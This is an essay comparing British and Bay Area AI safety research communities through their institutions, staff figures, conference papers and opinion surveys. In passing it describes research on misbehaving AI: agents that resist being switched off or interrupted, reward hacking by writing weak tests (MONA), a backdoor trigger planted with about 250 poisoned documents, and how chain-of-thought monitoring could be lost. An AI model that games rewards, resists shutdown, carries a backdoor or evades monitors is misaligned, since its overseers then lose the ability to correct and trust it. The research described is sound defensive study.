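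Even so, many of the best-known alumni of the Cambridge programme, which heavily emphasises governance, have gone to America. Any British habits they took with them were probably habits of governance research, which would already be familiar to a Washington think tank.

The 2024 MATS extension offers another reason to doubt that people had settled in London. Sixteen of its fellows, most of them at LISA, described their career plans, and between 30 and 50 per cent raised worries about visas or location, including the shortage of opportunities outside the Bay Area. Five months after the extension, 18 fellows replied to a follow-up survey. Six were doing independent research, four were working on doctorates and three had no job. Few had joined an institution that could have taught them a local way of working.

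London now has more such institutions, some of which owe their existence to Berkeley. Marius Hobbhahn went through MATS before starting Apollo Research, and MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. He has since advised ARENA's participants in London on their careers, and an Apollo researcher has supervised a team at LASR.

Interpretability is probably the clearest example of a tradition that has become established in Britain. At ARENA's course in January 2026, the speakers on the subject were Nanda and two members of his team, Callum McDougall (who founded ARENA) and Arthur Conmy. Conmy now takes MATS fellows too, and interviews some of the people Nanda has no room for. A newcomer can learn the subject from McDougall's exercises, do her first project with Conmy and find a job at AISI without leaving London. Much of what she learns will have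 started in San Francisco, but her teachers work in London and may by now have different ideas about what it is for.

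## Google DeepMind and the American company offices

Neither claim about British AI safety fits Google DeepMind well. It started in London five years before OpenAI and eleven before Anthropic, so it can't have begun as a Californian branch. Neel Nanda and his team teach interpretability in London as its employees. But a Californian company has owned it for most of its history, and Anca Dragan, who directs its work on AI safety and alignment, is also an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley.

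### The founders and their American friends

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng*, DeepMind was Google's largest acquisition in Europe.

The conference that led to Peter Thiel's investment was the 2010 Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute ran for people who expected AI to transform the world. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists talks by Hassabis on combining neuroscience with machine learning, by Legg on measuring intelligence, and by Yudkowsky. Jaan Tallinn, who later helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also invested. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that is evidently his own, he explained that his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended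 up with about 1 per cent of the company.

Legg was closer to these people than Hassabis was. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours for his biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". In the same passage, which a LessWrong reviewer quotes in *Book review*, Mallaby adds that Hassabis shared the crowd's assumption that the safest way to build superintelligence was for a single group to do it. Mallaby calls this the "singleton" scenario, using Bostrom's term. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre, like the one in New Mexico that built the atomic bomb.

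Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman helped to end that hope. According to Mallaby, DeepMind invited them to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, and they used what they heard there about the company's plans to help set up a rival, OpenAI. The account reflects Hassabis's point of view, and Musk would probably tell it differently. But if it is roughly right, OpenAI began partly as a Californian response to a London company, which weakens the view that London is the place that receives ideas.

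### Hassabis on staying in London

At a London event described in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Kamal Ahmed, 2026), Hassabis gave several reasons for keeping DeepMind away from Silicon Valley. He said that American companies were overlooking talented people in Britain, and that he expected to have them to himself for four or five years. He also wanted to prove that a company like his could succeed in Britain. These are business and personal reasons, and a founder could hold them while still copying California's approach.

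His other reason is that AI will affect the whole world, so its makers "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S." He thought people elsewhere would bring a different view of its ethics and uses. Suleyman made a similar point when DeepMind had about 250 staff, telling a technology conference that it had helped to be "somewhat removed" from the Valley's way of doing things (Business Insider's *DeepMind cofounder*). Founders like to describe their companies as different, so these remarks are better evidence of their intentions than of how DeepMind turned out.

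Mallaby describes DeepMind's leaders as seeing themselves as scientists and looking down on engineering. They dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The LessWrong reviewer thinks this attitude hurt DeepMind, because it led the company to underestimate, around 2019, how much language models would improve just by being made bigger. According to the book's blurb, as reproduced on Books Mandala's page for *The Infinity Machine*, this "is not at heart a Silicon Valley story", and Hassabis is a furious critic of the Valley who takes its money.

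A company's theory of how AI will arrive affects which dangers its safety researchers study. DeepMind expected to build it through agents that learned by trial and error, as its programs had learned Atari games and Go. So in 2017 its safety researchers published a set of small grid-shaped puzzles to test such agents, including whether an agent would disable its own off switch. OpenAI's researchers were soon working mostly on language models, so for a few years London's largest AI company had its own problems to study. This difference faded after ChatGPT, when DeepMind also had to build language models and its safety teams began to study them.

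### How a head office directs a branch

Suppose a researcher in an American company's London office wants to know whether a model behaves worse after working alone for a week. She first needs computing time, which managers at headquarters allocate by subject. If they need tests of biological knowledge before the next release, she may spend the spring on those instead.

If she gets the computing time, she will run her experiment on a model that colleagues in California trained, using software they wrote. Some experiments take an afternoon with that software and others take a month, so she will tend to do the quick ones. Before she can publish, colleagues will check that her paper gives nothing useful to competitors, and after two or three papers she will know what they approve. She will also fly to San Francisco a few times a year, meet the people who decide on promotions, and learn more about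 what they find interesting. All of this can shape her views without anyone telling her what to think.

A DeepMind engineer told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that when something at Google performs badly, the company usually responds with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could hold back some generative AI papers for six months.

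DeepMind has also influenced its American parent company. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian research group, and put Hassabis in charge of both. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Hassabis then introduced "strike teams", which moved researchers onto shared code and gave them a definite goal. He had learned this method in the British games industry, and some Californian researchers now worked this way too.

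### Gemini moves to California

This influence has probably weakened since. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, was already due to move from London to California when Google gave him wider duties in June 2025 (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). In August 2026 he took over running DeepMind. He reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and oversees the Gemini models and frontier research. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and said he would advise Kavukcuoglu from the London office (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*).

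Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. A Google spokesperson denied it, saying that much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research. The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* supports the engineers' view, noting that oversight of Gemini moved when Kavukcuoglu did. The engineers were anonymous and upset, and the spokesperson had an interest in reassuring people, but nobody disputes that Kavukcuoglu, who is in charge of Gemini, now works in California. A MoneyWeek column, *London's King's Cross*, says that Hassabis made staying in London for ever a condition of the 2014 sale. If so, the condition kept DeepMind's offices in London but not control of its most important product.

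The change may be smaller for the safety teams, because their leadership already spanned the Atlantic. In a 2024 summary of their work, the company's AGI safety researchers named four leaders and a senior sponsor. The leaders were Dragan; Rohin Shah, whose doctorate at Berkeley she had helped supervise; Allan Dafoe, who had come from GovAI in Oxford; and Dave Orr, who had come from elsewhere in Google. The sponsor was Legg, in London. Two years before Hassabis stepped back, therefore, Berkeley had at least as much influence on the group as Oxford did.

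London staff have recently tried to get more say over what Google does with their work. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 Google employees signed a protest letter, and Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned. In May a group in London began trying to unionise, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt at a frontier AI company. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. Unlike the protest, the union bid was specific to Britain, and British employment law may explain that better than any difference in beliefs about AI.

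### Anthropic and OpenAI in London

Anthropic opened its first London office in 2023, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI announced much larger offices in the city. *Anthropic Plots Major London Expansion* places the new Anthropic office in the same neighbourhood as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, so a researcher could move between these companies without relocating.

| Company | Staff in early 2026 | Of whom researchers | New office |
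|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2,000 in Britain | No separate figure | Platform 37 |
| Anthropic | More than 200 in London | About 60 | Room for about 800 |
| OpenAI | About 200 in London | About 30 | Room for 544, due to open in 2027 |

The DeepMind figure comes from City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, and the OpenAI figures come from Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) and RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. The new offices suggest that Anthropic could quadruple its London staff and OpenAI could more than double its own, though they may not fill all the desks. Other companies are expanding too. AI firms leased 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 (Constantin, *US AI giants are flocking to London*, 2026).

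It is unclear how many of Anthropic's 60 researchers work on safety. Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026), citing a LinkedIn post by Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the region, describes them as AI safety researchers, while IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) calls them AI researchers. If the first description is right, Anthropic has one of the largest groups of safety researchers in Britain, more than half the size of AISI's technical staff when AISI last gave a round number. White has also said that Anthropic came to Britain partly for "institutions that understand what's at stake with AI safety" (Quinn, in *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*). This is plausible, since Anthropic can hire people whom AISI and the London fellowships have trained, although White is a sales executive and the remark flatters her hosts.

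OpenAI has made a bigger promise about independence. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that London staff would "own key components" of its frontier research. City AM's report includes safe model development among them, and Particle.news' *OpenAI Elevates London to Its Biggest Research Hub Outside the U.S* adds reliability and performance evaluation. This will make London a real centre of safety research if staff there decide which questions to ask about those components, but it will only add jobs if they carry out a defined part of a plan written in San Francisco. Companies rarely publish a branch's reporting lines, so outsiders will have to judge by the results.

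OpenAI uses the word "safety" broadly. Its advertisement for a London post, *Data Scientist, Safety*, lists stopping fraud and protecting vulnerable users as well as preventing misalignment. The post belongs to the company's Trust and Safety group. Few people in Berkeley or London would count someone who spends her days catching fraudsters as part of the AI safety field.

Executives at headquarters can also change their plans for Britain. RTÉ noted that OpenAI had paused its main British data centre project a week before announcing its permanent London office.

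### Research led from London

The best test of a branch is whether it starts research that its headquarters would not have started. DeepMind passed this test in its early years. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind in London and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford studied how to stop a machine from learning to avoid its off switch. Armstrong also listed an affiliation with Yudkowsky's institute in Berkeley.

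Orseau and Armstrong imagined a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which brings a larger reward. When it rains, someone switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot may then learn that going outside brings little reward, and stay indoors even on dry days, when it should be fetching boxes. They proved that this depends on how the robot learns. With a common method called Q-learning, the robot judges an action by the best thing it could do next, so in the long run interruptions don't distort what it learns. With a similar method, Sarsa, it judges an action by what actually happens next, including interruptions, so the method needs a small correction.

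The following year DeepMind and OpenAI researchers published a joint paper on training AI systems from human preferences. In this method, people repeatedly choose the better of two short clips of a system's behaviour. Three of the paper's six authors worked at DeepMind, and it makes little sense to call the method either British or Californian. Developers later used it to train ChatGPT and most of its rivals.

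A more recent DeepMind paper is *MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues. It deals with AI systems that learn to cheat over several steps. Suppose a model first writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Ordinary training gives each step credit for everything that follows:

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots$$

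The model can therefore earn more by writing feeble tests that any program would pass. MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement, $a_t$, of how useful the step is likely to be:

$$r_t + a_t$$

Under MONA, the model gains nothing by writing weak tests, because the step that writes them gets no credit when the program later passes. In the experiments, ordinary training produced this kind of cheating and MONA prevented it. But MONA also keeps the model from discovering plans whose value the overseer can't see in advance.

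Farquhar took his doctorate at Oxford, and Shah, the last author, took his at Berkeley. Working in Berkeley about ten years earlier, Paul Christiano had developed the idea of training a system on an overseer's approval. DeepMind's researchers turned it into a method they could test on language models. Their work is original, but researchers at Redwood or Anthropic would recognise the problem immediately and accept the same sort of experiment as evidence.

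An equivalent from the London staff of Anthropic or OpenAI is harder to find, because these companies' papers usually list the authors' company but not their city. The nearest example is a 2025 study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a model's training text. Alexandra Souly of AISI was the first author, and her co-authors came from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich.

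London researchers led a project with an American company on poisoning the training text of language models, but the project's leader worked for the British government. Souly and her colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every size, although the biggest model had learned from more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The result contradicted many researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

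### Colleagues and competitors

Independent groups in London benefit a lot from having these companies nearby. DeepMind's researchers supervise fellows and teams at LASR Labs, and people at small non-profits can ask them over lunch why an experiment failed. Joining a small non-profit is also less risky, because if it runs out of money there are other safety jobs in the same city. Before the American offices grew, someone who lost that job might have had to choose between applying to DeepMind and applying for a visa to work abroad.

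The companies also compete with these groups for staff, and because the field is short of senior researchers, losing one can do a lot of damage. For example, if a non-profit has three senior researchers who each supervise four juniors, and one leaves for Anthropic, the other two must each supervise six juniors or cancel projects.

Even Google finds it hard to keep staff. Several well-known London researchers, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left DeepMind for Anthropic in 2026. Employees told Nolan that colleagues were moving to companies that had not yet gone public, hoping to get rich when they did. Google responded with large bonuses. A charity that depends on eight-month grants can't pay such bonuses, although it can offer researchers more freedom to choose their subjects and publish their findings.

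Some people also leave the companies, as AISI's recruits from OpenAI and DeepMind did. Without a count of moves in both directions, it isn't possible to say whether London's independent groups have gained or lost staff overall. The companies could also weaken those groups' independence without hiring anyone. A young researcher who tests Anthropic's models for a non-profit and hopes to join the company in two years may describe an embarrassing result a little more gently.

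## Comparing the research and the opinions

If British AI safety has its own culture, its researchers should differ from Berkeley's in what they work on and what they believe, regardless of who pays them or where they trained. Most available data record people's employers but not their cities, so comparing the hubs requires assigning each organisation to one by hand.

### Staff in each hub

The best starting point is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalent staff worked on safety at each. The lists contain 604 technical staff at active organisations and 489 non-technical staff. Most of the non-technical staff work on policy and governance, but some are campaigners, forecasters or grantmakers.

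McAleese doesn't give locations, so the table below lists each organisation by its main office. Groups that work remotely or have no clear base are under "elsewhere", as is David Krueger's group, since he has left Cambridge for Montreal. The governance share is non-technical staff divided by all staff.

| Place | Technical staff | Non-technical staff | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| British hub | 128 | 146 | 53% |
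| Bay Area | 270 | 65 | 19% |
| Elsewhere | 206 | 278 | 57% |
| Whole field | 604 | 489 | 45% |

Britain's largest technical employers on the list are AISI (50 people), Google DeepMind (30) and Apollo Research (19). Its non-technical staff include 40 people at GovAI and 25 each at AISI and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre. The Bay Area's technical staff include 40 people at Anthropic, 31 at METR and 29 at Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Its largest non-technical employers are the AI Objectives Institute (16) and Open Philanthropy (15).

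By this count, governance makes up nearly three times as large a share of the work in Britain as in the Bay Area. AISI and DeepMind could easily distort the result, since AISI is part of the government and DeepMind belongs to a Californian company.

| How AISI and DeepMind count | British hub | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| As McAleese lists them | 53% | 19% |
| All AISI staff as technical | 44% | 19% |
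| All AISI staff as governance | 72% | 19% |
| AISI left out | 61% | 19% |
| DeepMind moved to the Bay Area | 58% | 20% |
| Both left out | 70% | 19% |

The British governance share ranges from 44 to 72 per cent, always well above the Bay Area's. Leaving out both organisations widens the gap, because most of their staff are technical. American companies don't explain the gap either, since the Bay Area's governance share is still only 21 per cent without OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

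McAleese's estimates have other problems, some of which readers pointed out. Someone from Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley counted about 18 technical staff there, compared with McAleese's 10. Someone from the Leverhulme Centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on subjects relevant to advanced AI, and expected a similar problem at other broad organisations, such as London's Ada Lovelace Institute. Anthropic is missing from the non-technical list. AISI now reports more than 100 technical staff, twice McAleese's figure.

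Britain's share falls to 39 per cent and the Bay Area's rises to 21 if all these corrections are right, only a quarter of the Ada Lovelace Institute's staff count, and Anthropic has ten governance staff, like OpenAI. Some American groups with scattered staff could also be counted as part of the Bay Area. Adding two of the largest, Epoch AI and the Future of Life Institute, to the original count would raise the Bay Area's share to 26 per cent. The gap narrows in both cases, but Britain still does proportionately more governance work.

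The row for everywhere else suggests that this is not peculiar to Britain. Its governance share is 57 per cent, slightly higher than Britain's 53. That row includes think tanks in Washington and the European Union's AI office, which alone accounts for 50 people, but without that office its share is also 53 per cent. On this measure Britain is much like the rest of the field, and the unusual place is the Bay Area, which has the companies and a great many technical non-profits near them.

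McAleese also gives each technical organisation a subject, which allows a rough comparison of topics. Evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do, account for 54 per cent of Britain's technical staff and 11 per cent of the Bay Area's. Interpretability accounts for 33 per cent in the Bay Area and none in Britain. The British figure is wrong, because Neel Nanda's team in London works on little else. Because each organisation gets only one subject, all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, while DeepMind's 30 come under "miscellaneous".

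The difference in evaluations is more believable, but it depends mostly on AISI. Without AISI, Apollo's 19 people make up 24 per cent of the remaining British technical staff. That is still about twice the Bay Area's proportion, but it comes from one organisation, which could move or change its subject.

### Papers at the main conferences

Counting papers avoids the guesswork about staff. In 2026 researchers used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The four classes were AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general work on capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, in the safety class. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which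 had not yet taken place.

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1% |
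| Control | 9 | 0.4% |

The remaining papers cover seven smaller topics, and both hubs' best-known specialities are among the least common. Governance research and tests for dangerous capabilities, which people associate with London, together make up 3.5 per cent of the papers. Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of ideal agents that Yudkowsky's institute pursued for years) and control (Redwood's speciality) together make up less than 2 per cent. Researchers in these subjects mostly publish reports, preprints and blog posts, so a comparison of conference papers would leave out much of the work that might distinguish the hubs and make them look more alike than they are.

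The group also searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for the names of safety organisations and funders, and found a connection in about 600 cases. MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila in Montreal with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's total is somewhat high because the group credited it with papers its members had only co-written or supervised, but didn't do the same for the companies. DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

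Two of those leaders, MATS and DeepMind, can't be assigned to a single hub because both have people on each side of the Atlantic. The published results give topics for the whole field and list organisations separately, so they don't show whether British-led papers cover different subjects from Californian ones. Anyone could investigate this using the group's public data, but would have to look up where each lead author was working at the time.

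Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* includes blog posts as well as papers and has the same limitation. It lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI, under the companies' names.

The conference study gives more detail on funding. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. Those 120 are about a fifth of the papers with a known connection to the safety organisations, but only 5 per cent of all the safety papers. Most of the growth comes from researchers whom neither hub employs or funds. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the group's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text the group could retrieve had such a link.

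These numbers are approximate. The line between safety and reliability is blurred, and a language model given only the abstract will sometimes misclassify a paper. The group thinks it missed about a tenth of the links to organisations. It also couldn't find safety organisations that weren't on its list.

### A much wider definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a very different impression of the field. It counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 by the country of their authors' organisations.

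| Country | AI safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Articles among the most cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 |
| Britain | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |

Britain ranks fourth for number of articles and third for highly cited ones. America produced 4.8 times as many articles as Britain with about five times the population, so the two countries produced almost the same number per person. About 13 per cent of the British articles were among the most cited, compared with 14 per cent of the American ones.

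No British university is among the ten most productive organisations. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, while Stanford has 445 and Berkeley has 412. Oxford and Cambridge are much less prominent in this ranking than in histories of ideas about existential risk. DeepMind has no separate entry in the top ten, though some of its papers may be counted under Google, which ETO lists as an American company.

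The two datasets disagree mainly because they count different things. ETO has five times as many articles from American organisations alone as the conference study found in the whole world. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias among the notable clusters of work in its data. ETO would therefore count a paper on whether a hiring program rejects too many women as AI safety, while the conference study would put it under ethics and fairness and leave it out. ETO also covers journals and many other venues, which brings in far more universities.

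The rankings also differ in how they assign credit. The conference study searched papers for safety organisations on its authors' own list, and credited MATS even when a paper mentioned it only in the acknowledgements. ETO counts papers by the authors' employers, so a fellow who gives a university as her affiliation adds to that university's total. The same paper can therefore be evidence of a Berkeley fellowship's importance in one dataset and of Carnegie Mellon's in the other.

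ETO's broad definition is useful for assessing Britain's research on trustworthy AI, and by that measure Britain seems about as productive as America for its size. But the definition is a poor guide to the community that formed around catastrophic risk, because it probably includes the Oxford academics who think that community has chosen the wrong problem.

### What people believe about the risk

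Surveys of opinion could show differences that publication counts miss. The best comparison by place comes from a five-year-old survey that wasn't designed to make one. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and published 44 replies in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. In the second question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

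Bensinger removed the names but kept the affiliations of the 27 people who gave one. Ten were at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and 17 were at Bay Area organisations. Sorting their answers to the second question gives these figures.

| Affiliation | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 10 | 15% | 27% |
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 26% | 21% |
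| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 43% | 35% |
| Russell's centre or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% |
| All Bay Area except MIRI | 12 | 30% | 29% |

People in Oxford gave lower estimates than people in the Bay Area, but without MIRI's five replies the two means are almost the same. The Oxford median is still only half the Bay Area median. However, six of the ten people in Oxford answered 15 per cent or less and the other four answered 40 or more, so one or two different replies could have moved their median a long way.

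The largest difference is between two Californian organisations. MIRI's staff put the risk at 80 per cent on average and OpenAI's at 21. A researcher who moved to OpenAI from Oxford in 2021 would have found the opinions there much more familiar than a researcher from MIRI would have.

This is a small and possibly unrepresentative group. Only 38 per cent of those invited replied, and nobody gave DeepMind as an affiliation, so the Oxford respondents have to represent the whole British hub. Bensinger also warned that respondents might have adjusted their answers because they knew the organiser was pessimistic.

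A second survey at about the same time shows how much the method matters. It covered a wider range of organisations, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and its 75 respondents gave a median probability of 10 per cent for existential catastrophe due to AI, compared with 30 per cent on Bensinger's second question. Bensinger suggested some reasons in a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results* on effective altruism's main forum. People from MIRI made up about 19 per cent of those who gave an affiliation in the first survey and 2 per cent in the second. Respondents to the second survey also chose from a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. If choices like these can change a median by 20 points, a 15-point difference between Oxford and the Bay Area is weak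 evidence of a different culture.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024, draws on 17 interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven people expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the usual story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer had expected more agreement.

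The disagreements don't obviously follow geography. Krueger, who was teaching at Cambridge when the interviews began, thought human-level AI would need many components that nobody had invented yet. Adam Gleave and Daniel Filan, both in Berkeley, also doubted that making language models bigger would be enough. Krueger agreed with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that progress could become very fast once AI can do AI research. But he found it plausible that the dangerous transition would take less than a month, while she expected it to take between several months and a couple of years.

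When asked about the field's mistakes, interviewees mentioned too much theoretical argument, too little independent thought and a long neglect of policy. Advocates of a distinct British culture often make the same complaints about Berkeley. Someone from MIRI might have answered some of these complaints, but nobody there was available for an interview. The interviews also can't show which opinions are more common in which city, because the interviewer spoke to only 17 people and chose them partly for their variety.

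No newer survey seems to compare the two hubs' opinions about timelines, risk or policy. The closest is the 2024 survey of effective altruists, in which British respondents gave AI risk a slightly higher priority than American ones. A February 2026 survey covered people attending a meeting of leaders in existential-risk work. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. The published results don't include where respondents work.

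The same leaders said the field should put more effort into advocacy and governance. Only 15 per cent put technical safety research among their three priorities. If people across the field now want more policy work, Britain's larger share of governance work may stop being distinctive. One critic complained that the organisers had mostly invited people who shared a single outlook, which the critic named after effective altruism and two buildings, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. Another critic listed five groups with different views, including MIRI, Anthropic and academic machine-learning researchers. Neither critic divided the field into British and Californian schools.

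*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that familiarity with AI safety arguments predicts opinion better than location does. Only 21 per cent of the AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument in *Superintelligence* that most goals would lead an AI to resist being switched off. Those who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, although people who are already worried may also be more likely to seek them out. Either way, researchers in London and Berkeley read the same forums, so their estimates of the risk probably don't differ greatly.

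### Writing papers together

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had 41 authors, who came from most of the important organisations in both hubs. The two lead authors were Tomek Korbak of AISI and Mikita Balesni of Apollo, both in London. The others included Geoffrey Irving and Neel Nanda in London, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood in Berkeley, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

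The paper is about AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, a person or another program can read the plan and stop the model. Korbak, Balesni and their colleagues warned that developers could lose this advantage, for instance if training rewarded reasoning that only looked harmless, or if new designs let models reason without words. They asked developers to measure how much the written reasoning reveals and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release a model.

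Forty-one people with different employers could therefore agree on a problem, on what counted as evidence and on what companies should do. But a joint statement attracts people who already agree, and one paper can't show how often the hubs work together.

International collaboration is also normal in AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the rate of collaboration between countries peaked at about 36 per cent between 2015 and 2019, and that Britain is among the countries most involved in a network centred on the United States and China. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant research links with 46 countries, while Britain and the members of the European Union were only loosely connected to one another. A British safety researcher with American co-authors may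 simply be behaving like other British AI researchers.

A proper test would compare the number of joint papers with the number to expect if location made no difference. Suppose a fraction $b$ of the two hubs' researchers are British and they choose co-authors at random. The expected share of pairs with one person in each hub is

$$2b(1-b)$$

McAleese's figures are 128 technical staff in Britain and 270 in the Bay Area, so $b$ is about 0.32 and the expected share is about 44 per cent. The real share is bound to be lower, since people tend to write papers with colleagues in the same building. It would be more informative to compare it with the share for two American cities that nobody thinks have separate cultures, such as Berkeley and Boston.

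Nobody seems to have published this calculation for AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* comes closest, using co-authorship to measure the distance between safety and ethics researchers. A similar study could label authors by city instead. However, *Mind the Gap!* excludes anyone with only one paper, because their links are too sparse to analyse, and this removes more than three-quarters of the authors. The same rule would exclude many newcomers who have just finished a fellowship, whose habits would be particularly interesting.

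### Common facts and common habits

Even if London and Berkeley produced identical research, this wouldn't prove that they shared a culture. Suppose a team in each city tests the same model and finds that it behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. Both teams will probably start studying how models recognise a test. They might do so because they read the same forum, or because the model does behave that way, which two teams who had never heard of each other would also have noticed.

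The field's recent history fits both explanations. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes a shift from broad strategy and agent foundations towards interpretability, evaluations and control, though it warns that its timeline partly reflects which events its author collected. Language models gave researchers everywhere something to experiment on, which is enough to explain the shift. But the researchers also had the same funders and fellowships, so they could have followed one another.

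Interpretability is the largest topic in the conference study, and most of the safety papers there have no known link to the field's own organisations or funders. Since researchers with no connection to Berkeley also choose interpretability, its popularity in London can be explained without Berkeley's influence. Control is better evidence of that influence, because it hardly appears at the conferences, yet ARENA teaches it in London under the name that Redwood gave it in Berkeley.

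Timing could help too. If both hubs take up a subject within weeks of a new model's release, the model is the likely cause. If London takes it up six months after a much-discussed post from Berkeley, when the models haven't changed, imitation is more likely.

The most useful cases are those where everyone has the same facts but must interpret them. Christopher Summerfield's team, for example, looked at much the same results as the researchers they criticised, but wanted stronger evidence before calling the behaviour scheming. To test whether this caution is British, someone could give the same 50 transcripts of models misbehaving to researchers in London and Berkeley, without saying where the transcripts came from, and ask which ones show a model pursuing a goal of its own. The comparison would need psychologists and machine-learning engineers from both places, to separate the effects of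 professional training from those of location.
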